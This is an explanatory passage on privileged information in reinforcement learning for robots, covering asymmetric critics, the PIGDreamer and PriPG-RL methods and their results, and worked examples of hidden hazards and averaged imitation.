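*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) uses the term "privileged information" for facts that a simulator provides in training but the finished robot can't measure, such as exact speeds or contact forces. Designers can give these facts to the critic, the network that predicts future reward or cost, because the critic is used only while the policy is learning.

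Suppose a camera image looks the same whether or not there is a hazard behind a box, and both cases are equally likely. Driving on has a cost of 10 if the hazard is there and 0 if it isn't. A critic that receives only the image has to learn the average cost of 5 from outcomes of 0 and 10, while one that also receives the hazard's presence can learn both values exactly. The policy still has to treat the two cases alike, so the better-informed critic's updates to it are, on average, the same as if the cost were 5. Ebi, Ernst and colleagues (2025), in *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic*, show that a critic can use any signal that depends on the state without biasing the policy's updates. In their experiments, well-chosen signals worked at least as well as the full state.

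*PIGDreamer* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to safe reinforcement learning. The policy sees only small camera images, while the critics for reward and cost also receive privileged facts such as the positions of hazards and the robot's velocity. During training, representation alignment pulls the latent state that the policy computes from images towards one computed from both the images and the privileged facts. On three tasks with walking robots, the average reward was 10.7, compared with 4.5 for a similar method without privileged information. The average cost was about the same, at 4.6 for PIGDreamer and 4.2 for the other method.

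Most of the benefit depended on the alignment. When Huang and colleagues removed it but kept the privileged critics, the agent did only slightly better than one with no privileged information. Alignment teaches the policy to pick up visible clues to the hidden facts, such as changes between images that show how fast the robot is moving, and the policy can still use those clues after training. On a button-pressing task with moving objects, the full method brought no improvement, and even giving the policy the privileged facts directly did not help.

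It is also unclear how safe the trained agents are. One of the paper's tables lists costs of 0.9 to 2.0 on five navigation tasks, but another lists 4.2, 6.8 and 12.5 on three of the same tasks, where the limit was 2.

Huang and colleagues also argue, from a theorem, that agents without privileged information underestimate future risk. The theorem compares the best value an agent could achieve with and without seeing the state, but it treats cost as a reward to maximise. The inequality is reversed for an agent that minimises cost. If a hazard with a cost of 10 is equally likely to be in either of two corridors, an agent that sees it incurs no cost, while one that doesn't incurs an average cost of 5. A critic that predicts costs as if the policy could see the hazard would therefore underestimate the risk. A critic that predicts the costs of the policy's actual behaviour avoids this mistake.

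### What the policy still lacks at run time

After training, the policy keeps what it has learned about where hazards usually are, which visible clues predict them and how much distance to leave. It still can't tell apart two situations that have produced the same observations.

In *PriPG-RL*, Amiri, Amiri and colleagues (2026) trained a four-legged robot to walk past six obstacles using only its own position and the goal's. During training, a planner with access to the obstacles' positions suggested movements, and the policy learned partly by imitating them. The finished policy reached the goal in every simulated test, compared with 35 per cent for an earlier method with a similar guide, and a real robot also avoided the obstacles. However, the obstacles never moved, so the policy could memorise their positions, as Hao's arm did, and the robot would walk into an obstacle moved into its path.

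Imitation can even be dangerous when the teacher's actions depend on something the student can't observe. Amiri and colleagues train a policy to imitate a planner, and show that where several hidden situations look the same to the policy, this training pulls it towards a weighted average of the planner's actions. They reduce the pull where the critic rates the policy's own action more highly. Suppose a teacher can see a pillar's radius, which is equally likely to be 30 or 80 mm, and always passes 20 mm from the surface. It therefore passes 50 or 100 mm from the centre. A student that copies the average aims to pass at 75 mm, which is 5 mm inside the larger pillar. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* advises that such a student needs either more sensors or a robust response of its own. Here the robust response is to pass at 100 mm every time, though this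 makes the detour around small pillars longer than necessary.
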